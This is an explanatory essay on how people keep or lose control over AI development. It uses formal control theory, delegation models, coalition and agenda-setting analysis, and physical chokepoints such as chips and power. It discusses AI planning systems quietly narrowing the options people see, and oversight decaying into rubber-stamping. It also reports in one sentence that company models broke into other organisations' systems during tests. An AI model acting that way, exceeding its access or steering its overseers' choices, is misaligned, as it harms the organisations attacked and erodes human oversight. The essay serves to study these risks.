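# Who steers AI development while people still decide what happens physically, and how that control could be lost

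## What does it mean to steer AI development while people still decide what happens physically?

Steering AI development means choosing which AI systems to build, how fast, and for what ends. People still do most of the physical work this requires, including building data centres, running power stations and installing chips. AI systems do a growing share of the intellectual work that comes before it, such as designing experiments, writing code and drafting plans. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether doing the physical work is enough for people to keep control of the direction of development. They disagree partly because they use the word "control" to mean different things.

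Suppose a company that develops AI asks the manager of one of its data centres to switch on a new computing cluster of several thousand specialised chips, housed in one hall with their own power supply and cooling. The cluster is for a training run that an AI system proposed and planned. The AI system also wrote the documents for the run, and a vice-president has signed the approval. The manager has a long file, a checklist and a slot on Thursday morning. Nobody can start the cluster remotely, so if the manager doesn't switch it on, the run won't start that day.

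A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until its outputs fit the training data or score better on set tasks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it needs a building, a grid connection and people on site. But much of the work is not physical. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next).

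An AI agent chooses intermediate steps, acts through software tools, checks the results and continues without needing approval at every stage. A program that answers a question and stops is not an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat an agent's autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment that implies nothing about whether it is conscious. They add that a company may give wide permissions to an agent that performs poorly on long tasks.

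Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" as purely structural, so the loop can run through many systems and no single one has to rewrite its own code. Writers also use "self-improvement" for more modest processes, even a model revising its own answer, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts these uses into four categories. Anthropic reserves the full term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with complete autonomy, and said in June 2026, "We are not there yet." The work on the manager's cluster would be one turn of the loop if the planning system is helping to train the model that will replace it.

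Most of the case is plausible. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that agents already run complete research workflows, from generating ideas through running experiments to writing papers. At Anthropic, engineers can give Claude a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method, though the company reports that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. The invented part is an AI system that proposes what a company should do with its newest cluster.

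### From the goal to the switch

The chain begins with a goal. The company's board wanted a model that could handle month-long engineering projects, and wanted it before a competitor had one. The board could have chosen a different goal, and investors could have pushed it to, so people decided this part unless they took the goal from an AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that organisations increasingly take their stated objectives directly from AI-generated roadmaps, instead of using them as one input among several.

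Agents then ran several hundred small experiments, and the planning system used the results to pick three candidate designs for the head of research. No person decided which designs to leave out. The head of research could choose one of the three or ask for a fourth, but asking for a fourth required some idea of what it might look like, and the results that would have supplied that idea were in logs nobody had read.

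The plan specified the data mix, schedule, chip count and power budget for the chosen design. Engineers could correct any line of it, but to change its substance they would have had to redo the analysis, which would have taken weeks of their own time or another AI system to check the work. The vice-president could have refused to sign, but that would have left the company with a deadline and no run, since every worked-out plan available came from the same source. The manager can keep the hall switched off on Thursday, but by Friday the company can find a deputy or move the run to another site.

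The manager has physical discretion, the ability to carry out or refuse a physical act. The vice-president has formal control, the recognised right to make a decision or overrule it. Practical control is the ability to make the outcome follow one's own judgement, and it cannot be inferred from a job title. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority. One can test for practical control by supposing that the person had judged differently. If the manager had thought the run reckless, it would have started a day late. If the vice-president had preferred a smaller and safer model, the company would have ended up with no model rather than the one the vice-president wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the extreme case, in which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone.

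Most steering happens when someone sets the goal and draws up the options. But an AI system that draws up the options is not necessarily in charge. If its plan was the best way to reach the board's goal, and the board would have noticed and changed course otherwise, then the board steered, even if no member could explain the mix of data. Whether the board steered therefore depends on whether it would have noticed that a plan didn't serve its goal best.

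### What being in control takes

Chin and colleagues say that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. Their own definition draws on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. An entity is in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The entity may be a person, a company, a research community, or even an AI system whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. Its "system" is whatever it uses to reach its goal. A person can have their own goals and also be part of another entity's system. The site manager, for example, wants an orderly start and no fire, and is also part of the system the company uses to get its model.

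Under the clause about foregone conclusions, getting the outcome one wants is not enough to show control. People reliably get a sunrise, but they do not control it. Similarly, a manager who wants the cluster on and sees it come on has not shown control if a deputy was ready to turn it on anyway. Nor does a board's satisfaction with a plan show control if the board would have approved any plan it received.

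The definition also includes four conditions. The entity must be able to set and change its goals. Its system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to handle disturbances. The goals of the system's parts must also be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

Goals come in levels, from operational goals, such as starting the pumps before the chips, through tactical and strategic goals up to ideals. The manager can set and change operational goals freely, but cannot change the purpose of the run. If a coolant pipe leaks, the manager can move the start from Thursday to Monday and still keep the higher goal of a safe site. People higher up may also find it hard to change goals. Chin and colleagues note that an owner who has paid a great deal for an AI system may be reluctant to change what it works towards. Similarly, a company that has bought the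 chips and contracted for the power is fully entitled to drop the plan but has a strong reason to continue.

The manager is better placed to act in the loop than to sense, because the switch works but the gauges show only temperature and load. To learn what the model will be able to do and why the company wants it, the manager depends on a file that the planning system wrote about its own plan. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby that a good regulator needs a good model of the thing it regulates. The manager has a good model of the building but relies on the planning system for a model of the run.

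*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using a method from safety-critical industries. It represents an organisation as a controller, the sensors and actuators it works through, and the process it controls. AI may be part of the controller or the controlled process, and the whole system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. In the data centre, the same AI system is part of what people are supposed to control, and it also writes much of what they read about it. The paper analyses a simple arrangement and leaves controllers that are part human and part AI, like this company's, to later work.

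A system has what Ashby called requisite variety if it has enough capacity to respond to disturbances. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, or a manager who has forty minutes to check a file that takes a week. Chin and colleagues also separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. The manager's ability to refuse adds to intrinsic variety. But it adds hardly anything to effective variety, which is what Ashby's law concerns, if a late start costs the manager a bonus, the file always looks in order and no manager at the company has ever said no. This distinction bears more directly on physical discretion than any other in the framework, because the number of people who could stop something is little evidence of whether anyone would.

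Alignment is meant broadly here. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and a goal that has no effect on the other is irrelevant to it, like the delivery driver's guitar lessons in the paper's running example. The site manager's bonus for on-time starts helps the company's schedule but works against its interest in having someone scrutinise odd plans. The planning system may be optimising a proxy, such as a benchmark score, that differs from what the board wanted. Enforcing alignment usually narrows what a part can do, while giving the part more freedom leaves more room for misalignment. For example, a manager with real power to refuse can stop a bad plan, but head office sees a risk that the manager will also block good ones.

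### Whose control, and of which goal

No entity meets the four conditions perfectly, so Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree and tie it to particular goals. They define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s has a high chance of reaching it. Somebody is in control of a goal g if they have some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The manager can use gauges, a checklist and the switch to meet the goal "the cluster starts only when the cooling is sound", but has no such system for "the company does not train this model". Although the function returns only yes or no, control is still a matter of degree because the thresholds for "plausible" and "reliable" vary with the context. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave these thresholds open, which is sensible for a definition meant to cover both thermostats and governments, but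 it also means that two observers could apply the definition to the same data centre and disagree.

People can lose control of a lower goal without losing control of a higher one. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company meets its deadlines without deciding how each driver takes a corner. Likewise, a board that lets AI agents choose the method may not have given up anything it cared about. Sceptics of these risks have a good point that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action. Sienicki and Sienicki, who write about human extinction and permanent disempowerment, concede this.

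Enough failures at a lower level can remove control at a higher one. A delivery company that loses one truck still controls its deadlines, but it loses that control if an earthquake stops most of its fleet. Refusals work similarly. One site manager's refusal delays the company by a day, but the same refusal at every site it could use would stop the training run. Whether site managers control training runs therefore depends on whether we mean one manager or all of them acting together, so a claim about control has to name both the holder and the level.

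People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. Suppose the plan rests on a mistaken assumption about the training data, the summary repeats it, and the reviewers rely on the summary because they are short of time. The run goes ahead and produces a model that the board did not want. The planning system has gained nothing, and may have had no goal in the matter. Chin and colleagues offer the payments company Klarna as a similar real case. Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its headcount. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. For a while the company was less able to serve its customers, but no AI system had gained power as a result. Across a whole economy, such losses could add up to what other writers call gradual disempowerment.

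Most definitions of loss of control would not count the failed training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. The European Union's Code of Practice, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company whose staff can still turn off the hall looks fairly safe under both definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to covering this case because it includes people who passively cede control, but its definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining it.

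The narrower definitions have some merit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed meaning in the literature and proposed grading events by severity and persistence. The grades run from "deviation", through a bounded loss that people can contain at great cost, to a strict loss that is permanent and as severe as extinction. Stix and colleagues worry that using the term loosely leads to false alarms. Their worry applies to the definition used by Chin and colleagues, which counts even a missed train as a small loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this and focus on whether a loss is recoverable.

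Chin and colleagues also face the opposite objection, that nobody ever had control to lose. Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists they discuss, hold that outsiders can perturb a complex system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the theorists' own recommendations, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are close to what the paper means by control. They add that without the word, one cannot distinguish situations where intervention reliably works from those where it does not. This reply seems right for the data centre. A board that can find out what its planning system left off the shortlist, and can get a different plan by asking for one, is much better placed than a board that can only reject plans, even if nobody can command a company of several thousand people and as many agents.

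## When does the person with the final say really decide?

A person with the final say really decides when they know enough to choose for themselves. When they don't, their best move is often to accept what a better-informed subordinate proposes, and then the subordinate has in effect decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this, and economists have since applied the model to AI. The paper's "formal authority" corresponds to formal control, and its "real authority" to practical control. In its opening example, shareholders have limited control over a board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

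### A boss who hasn't read the file

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and suggests one. In the data-centre case, the vice-president is the principal and the planning system is the agent. Several projects are possible, and they all look alike until someone investigates. Each would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit. Doing nothing brings both zero, and at least one project is so bad that neither would pick one at random.

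The principal's favourite project, worth B to the principal, may differ from the agent's favourite, worth b to the agent. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, and if the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets βb. The numbers α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and they measure how closely their interests align. If α is 1, the principal loses nothing by letting the agent choose.

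Both parties investigate. The principal learns every project's payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does so with probability e. Learning costs them effort, g_P(E) and g_A(e), which rises ever more steeply as they approach certainty. A principal who has learned the payoffs picks their own favourite, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent has learned them, it suggests its own favourite and the principal accepts, because αB is better than nothing. If neither has, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

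Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The middle term in each line covers the cases where the agent decides. The principal fails to learn the payoffs with probability 1 − E, and the agent independently learns them with probability e, so the agent decides with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the vice-president works out the payoffs 80% of the time and a human planner does so half the time. Then E = 0.8 and e = 0.5, and the planner decides 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. Now suppose an AI system that works out the payoffs 95% of the time replaces the planner, and proposals arrive so fast that the vice-president can work out the payoffs for only one in ten. Then E = 0.1 and e = 0.95, and the AI system decides 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases, even though the vice-president still has the right to overrule any proposal.

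Whether the vice-president ends up better or worse off depends on α. Leaving effort aside, the expected payoff goes from 0.8B + 0.1αB to 0.1B + 0.855αB, which is an improvement if α is above about 0.93. If α is 0.5, the payoff falls from 0.85B to about 0.53B. The agent's share of decisions measures how much control has moved, but judging whether that shift is a problem also requires knowing α. People who think delegation to AI is harmless are in effect claiming that α is close to 1.

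E falls even if the principal isn't lazy. Differentiating the principal's payoff gives (1 − αe)B as the marginal benefit of investigating, because learning the payoffs helps only when the agent would have chosen worse or not at all. With α at 0.8, that benefit is 0.6B when the agent learns the payoffs half the time and 0.24B when it learns them 95% of the time. A perfectly rational vice-president therefore reads less as the planning system improves, even without automation bias.

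Aghion and Tirole find other conditions that give the agent more real authority while the principal keeps every formal right. A principal who is overloaded or in a hurry investigates each proposal less. The sooner a product will go out of date, the sooner the principal stops investigating and approves the proposal. They remark that company directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

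Adding approvers may not help. When several co-owners share the returns from a project, each has less reason to investigate and can hope that another will. If the cost of effort rises with its square, adding owners reduces the total amount of investigation, but if the cost rises much more steeply, adding owners increases it. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of academic peer review. Once AI passes a certain level of capability, people who would have declined to review a paper accept and let the AI do the work, so the pool of reviewers grows while their average effort falls. Requiring a second signature on the vice-president's form could likewise add a reviewer but lower the average effort.

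### When a bad plan costs more than a good one gains

Rubber-stamping is fairly safe in the basic model because the agent's favourite project is never expected to harm the principal. Aghion and Tirole mention cases where it might. A simple extension of their model, which is not in the 1997 paper, shows how the safety of rubber-stamping depends on this assumption. Suppose a good proposal brings a gain B, a bad one brings a loss L, and the chance that a proposal is good is p. Approving without investigating is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(B + L).

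If a bad proposal would lose as much as a good one would gain, approving it makes sense when it is more likely to be good than bad. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the probability that the proposal is good has to exceed 0.9. A vice-president facing those stakes should reject an unread plan from a system that is right 85% of the time. If the vice-president does so consistently, the system's share of decisions falls from 85.5% to zero.

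The principal can also get information by refusing to approve a proposal. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would lose money, a principal who knows nothing can still withhold approval until the agent shows that its proposal isn't the losing one. This only works if the principal can verify what the agent shows, so the agent would need to provide something like a test result that an engineer can reproduce, not just written reassurance.

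Estimating p is harder. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend checking AI drafts and when they can stop. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it, and ten hours to undo the damage if nobody finds it. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the person needs to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The same formula gives 29 clean audits for a threshold of 0.9 and 299 for a threshold of 0.99, which applies when the loss is 99 times the gain.

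Unlike an office that writes briefs, a company that trains a few frontier models a year can't collect 299 audits of its plans for frontier training runs. It has to estimate p from smaller runs and assume that the AI's record on them carries over to frontier runs. In Lijo's model, overestimating reliability is worse than underestimating it. When the true error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile, believing that the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lead to almost five times as much loss as believing it is ten times less reliable.

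The person approving may also have different stakes from the organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker can rationally skip checks that the institution would want. Similarly, in the extension above, a vice-president who stands to lose no more than they gain would approve anything with a better than even chance of success, while the company may need a nine in ten chance.

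Huang and colleagues also find that the change can be abrupt. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in the AI's quality or the worker's skill at checking can switch the best choice from one to the other. An organisation watching for a gradual decline in checking might therefore notice nothing until most of the checking has stopped. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible conclusion with a different model, in which people delegate some decisions to machines even though human input would have improved them.

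### An AI on the principal's side

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI in the opposite role in the Aghion-Tirole model, working for the principal. With probability E, the AI learns the payoffs at no extra cost and picks out the principal's favourite project. The agent is a human employee with their own preferences, such as a lorry driver who wants to drive through a friend's town. The company chooses whether the driver or the AI gets the final decision.

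The employee makes less effort as the AI improves, whoever has the final decision. If the AI has it, the employee's effort only matters when the AI has failed to learn the payoffs, so extra effort is worth (1 − E)b to them. If the employee has it, they can still fall back on the AI. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to fall asleep at the wheel.

The effect can be large enough to leave the company worse off with an AI than without one. In one version of their model, the employee's effort is 1 − E, and the company's payoff is EB + (1 − E)²αB when the AI decides. If the employee's interests match the company's completely (α = 1), the company gets B with no AI. With an AI that learns the payoffs half the time (E = 0.5), it gets only 0.5B + 0.25B = 0.75B, because the employee puts in half as much effort. Only a perfect AI brings the payoff back to B.

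Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could have, or one biased against the employee's interests, to keep the employee trying. But when a good enough AI is available, they expect the company to let it decide and to train it to replace the employee. That fits a period of mediocre AI followed by a fairly sudden transfer of authority. However, their AI always reports the owners' favourite project if it finds it, so in this model only the employee can lose control to the AI, not the owners.

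### When a group has the final say

Boards, legislatures and ministries make many of the decisions that steer AI, and a model with one boss explains little about how they decide. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

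They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. At first, all ten consist of people. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Trios with only people | Mixed trios | Trios with only AI |
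|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold a majority, with three of the five votes, but only one of the ten winning trios is all human. The three people can win without an AI vote only if they all agree, whereas the two AI systems need just one person to join them. This shift is visible only in the composition of the winning trios, because their number and size haven't changed. It matters most if the AI members vote together, which seems likely if they are copies of the same model. If they regularly disagreed, the people would have much more influence over the outcome.

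Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency. In the first, AI enfranchisement, AI systems replace committee members. In the second, human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. For example, if two members of a five-person committee that decides by majority leave and aren't replaced, the smallest group that can decide shrinks from three people to two, though it is still entirely human. In the third, agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who vote.

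In the model, the end state of the process is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A company would have reached this state if its planning systems had to agree to everything and their agreement was always enough. This structure doesn't by itself show that people have lost control, because that also depends on who is in the coalition. A committee of five people who can act only unanimously also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five members.

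The mathematics alone does not make the end state permanent either. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect permanence: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. These claims about how AI systems and institutions would behave need their own evidence.

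### Choosing what the group votes on

Agenda control doesn't require a vote. Suppose three directors must choose between a large training run, a small one, and waiting for more safety tests. Their preferences are:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Small | Wait |
| B | Small | Wait | Large |
| C | Wait | Large | Small |

Directors A and C prefer the large run to the small one, A and B prefer the small run to waiting, and B and C prefer waiting to the large run. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

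If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order determines the result. If it starts with large against small, large wins and then loses to waiting. If it starts with small against waiting, small wins and then loses to large. If it starts with waiting against large, waiting wins and then loses to small. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three outcomes by saving it for last, even if every director votes freely and honestly.

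Directors who see this coming can vote strategically, but the agenda setter keeps the same power. Suppose the first vote is large against small. The directors can work out that large would lose to waiting in the second round, while small would beat waiting. The first vote is therefore a choice between waiting and small, and small wins. Each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so the setter can get any of them by changing the order to allow for strategic voting.

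Ordering only has this effect when preferences form a cycle, because an option that would beat each of the others in a straight vote wins in any order. Leaving an option out can change the result in many more cases. If the file leaves out waiting, the large run beats the small one by two votes to one, even though B and C would both rather have waited. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options an AI system has excluded. The head of research who saw three candidate designs out of several hundred experiments was in this position.

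Voting rules limit agenda control without removing it. In the bargaining games of *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models represent three constituencies, and one model makes the only final offer. All three then vote, and a fallback takes effect if the offer fails. The plan with the highest payoff for the proposer benefits two constituencies and hurts the third. It can pass by majority, but the third constituency can block it under a unanimity rule. Two compromises also improve on the fallback, and one has a higher payoff for the proposer, so a proposer who needs every vote still gains something by choosing which plan to offer.

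If the coalition metrics count only the people with votes, they don't measure agenda control, because the three directors have three all-human winning pairs whether or not an AI system wrote the agenda. Measuring it takes other evidence. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles.

In 1997, Aghion and Tirole proposed counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, but warned that the count is hard to interpret because subordinates hold back projects they know won't get through. A vice-president who never overrules the planning system may have lost control of it. Or the system may have learned what the vice-president will reject, in which case the vice-president still shapes every plan without overruling any. To tell these apart, someone could change what the vice-president wants and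 see whether the proposals change.

### What if the AI doesn't want anything?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent prefers a particular project because it brings the agent benefits such as perks or a better career. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent is different because it pursues whatever objective someone has configured and has no interest of its own in gathering authority. The paper argues that power moves instead to the people who design and configure the agent, who often escape scrutiny. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) partly agrees. It says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this could change once agents act on behalf of many people and organisations with unknown objectives.

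The objection is important, but the central result still holds. The principal's payoff doesn't depend on why the agent's proposals differ from what the principal would have chosen. A carelessly specified objective lowers α just as an ambitious agent does. The model requires only that the AI system's recommendations lean in a fairly consistent direction.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) offers some evidence that alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values, can make the model's advice harder to change. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asked four language models for recommendations on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt and find the source. Park then added pressure, such as an imminent bankruptcy, and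 counted how often a model that had favoured the cautious option switched its majority recommendation. A version of Meta's Llama without alignment training switched in 66.7% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the tuned version. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 25% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

In a separate test of the two Llama versions, the untuned one ranked shareholders first among five groups in 69% of its answers and the tuned one in 28%, while the share of answers ranking customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The developer had changed whose interests came first, and a company using the model would have inherited the change. Park calls this stacked delegation, meaning that the company delegates to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The tests used small models and deliberately simple prompts, so the percentages may not carry over to the frontier models of late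 2026. A steady lean can also be welcome, since few boards would want a food-safety adviser that changed its mind under pressure. But these results support the view that AI advice leans in a particular direction and that vendors have considerable influence over it.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for a boss to accept some loss of control is that people stop showing initiative when the boss keeps overruling them. They conclude that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can't interfere too much. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system that has no stake in getting its way, because it won't try less hard after a refusal. People can examine its plans as closely as they like without discouraging it, and the only drawbacks are the time they spend and any delay.

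The same goes for candour. In the 1997 model, a subordinate gains by helping the boss become better informed only if β is greater than e. A subordinate that learns the payoffs 95% of the time would therefore keep quiet unless the boss's favourite project gave it more than 95% of the benefit it would get from its own favourite. An AI with no such private benefit doesn't have this reason to withhold information. Training might give some systems something that works like a private benefit, but that has to be established for each system and can't be derived from the model.

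### Buying a second opinion

The vice-president in the example has nobody else to ask, but a company could buy a second AI system to examine the first one's plans, much as Athey and colleagues give their principal an AI that investigates for free. If this raised E from 0.1 back to 0.8, the planning system's share of decisions would fall from 85.5% to 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, even though the system was as capable as before. The same progress that raises e can also raise E, which is the best reason to doubt that better AI must leave people with less control.

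A second system's usefulness as a check depends on whether it has information the first one didn't report and evaluates that information against the company's goals. A copy of the planning system would probably choose the same plan for the same reasons, and a rival built on similar data might miss many of the same things. Park cites economic work on advocacy, in which opponents with the right to appeal limit each other's selective reporting. An adviser assigned to find what the planner left out would fit that idea better than one asked whether the plan looks sound.

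When the two systems disagree, someone also has to choose between them. If the vice-president can't judge which is right and always follows the second, the second system has the real authority. But conflicting plans at least show that there is a choice to make, and the vice-president can ask each system to explain where the other went wrong. Meanwhile, human advice could become scarcer. In a model that MIT summarises, very accurate AI agents lead people to put less effort into learning, which gradually reduces the knowledge they share.

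### Approval over time

In the basic model, the principal approves or refuses once. Real projects come back for approval at several stages, which gives people more chances to notice a problem. A vice-president who has a 10% chance of understanding the plan at each of five stages has a 41% chance of understanding it at least once, if the chances are independent. But they may well not be independent. If the vice-president doesn't understand the plan at the first review because nobody has read the experiment logs, they probably won't understand it at the fifth for the same reason.

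Understanding is also less useful when it comes late. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project afterwards at a cost c. The principal then stops it only if the gain from doing so exceeds c. For a training run, c grows with each commitment the company makes, so a flaw that would have been enough to reject the plan in March may not be enough to stop the run in September.

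Repeated interaction can help people calibrate their trust. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Aghion and Tirole with a policy that adjusts an AI system's authority as evidence about the system comes in. A boss can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since the boss knows enough to overrule and chooses not to.

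But the adjustment is only as good as the evidence from each review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that a record of acceptances and rejections doesn't show which accepted results someone examined. Reviewers may also become less strict with practice, as *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests for people who repeatedly review AI-written code. Even careful reviewers can receive more material than they can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out an argument that review becomes nominal if this persists, provided that reviewers' capacity grows slowly and others can easily produce more. Under those conditions, a long run of approvals would make the planning system look more trustworthy each month but give the vice-president almost no evidence of whether p is above 0.9.

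## Who steers AI development today, and by what physical means?

The leaders of a few companies decide which frontier training runs to start. Investors, staff, chip makers, electricity suppliers and governments can each make a run harder to start, and some can stop one. Most of these groups used that power, or threatened to, in 2025 or 2026. This usually delayed one company or led it to change suppliers, while the rest of the field continued.

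### Why hardware is easier to stop than software

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it as often as they like, and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one data center at a time and stops working without power.

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC prints their extremely fine circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. A government with influence over any of these companies can therefore restrict a buyer's supply, and the buyer can't quickly find a replacement because a new chip factory takes years to build.

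The data centres that hold the chips also use a lot of power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the site is hard to hide.

A company can hide what such a site is computing much more easily than the site itself. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs are general-purpose. The same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, notes that companies have to split limited capacity between paying customers,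 training and open-ended research. Someone who wants to stop the training without cutting off the customers needs to know how the company is splitting that capacity, and usually has to rely on what the company tells them.

Stopping the supply of new chips takes effect slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and no chips had worn out, chips less than a year old would provide 60% of all capacity. A one-year halt in sales would then leave existing chips running, but the world would end the year with 40% of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

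Cutting the power stops a training run at once, but the effect may not last. Engineers save copies of the partly trained model as they go, so they can resume the run when the power returns or move it to another site.

Control over chips and power also does more to limit who can build the next frontier model than to stop people from reproducing an old one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for 168 hours. Hindustan Times recounts that the researcher Andrej Karpathy built a chatbot about as capable in three hours on eight chips, and that he and then an AI agent later cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes. That is about 1/400 of the chip-hours GPT-2 took, though faster chips account for part of the saving. Newer frontier models, however, still need more computing power than their predecessors.

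### Who has used their power over training runs?

Company leaders have the most direct power because they decide how the chips are used. In November 2026, Anthropic's leaders postponed their next model's pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

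OpenAI's leaders paused some model work in August. Days earlier, Anthropic had maintained that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, yet their leaders reached opposite conclusions about whether to pause. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release its new model, Astra, widely, but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

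Boards can replace company leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had formal but not practical control of the decision. The boards of six companies are now due to take on the smaller task of reviewing safety commitments under the White House accord described below.

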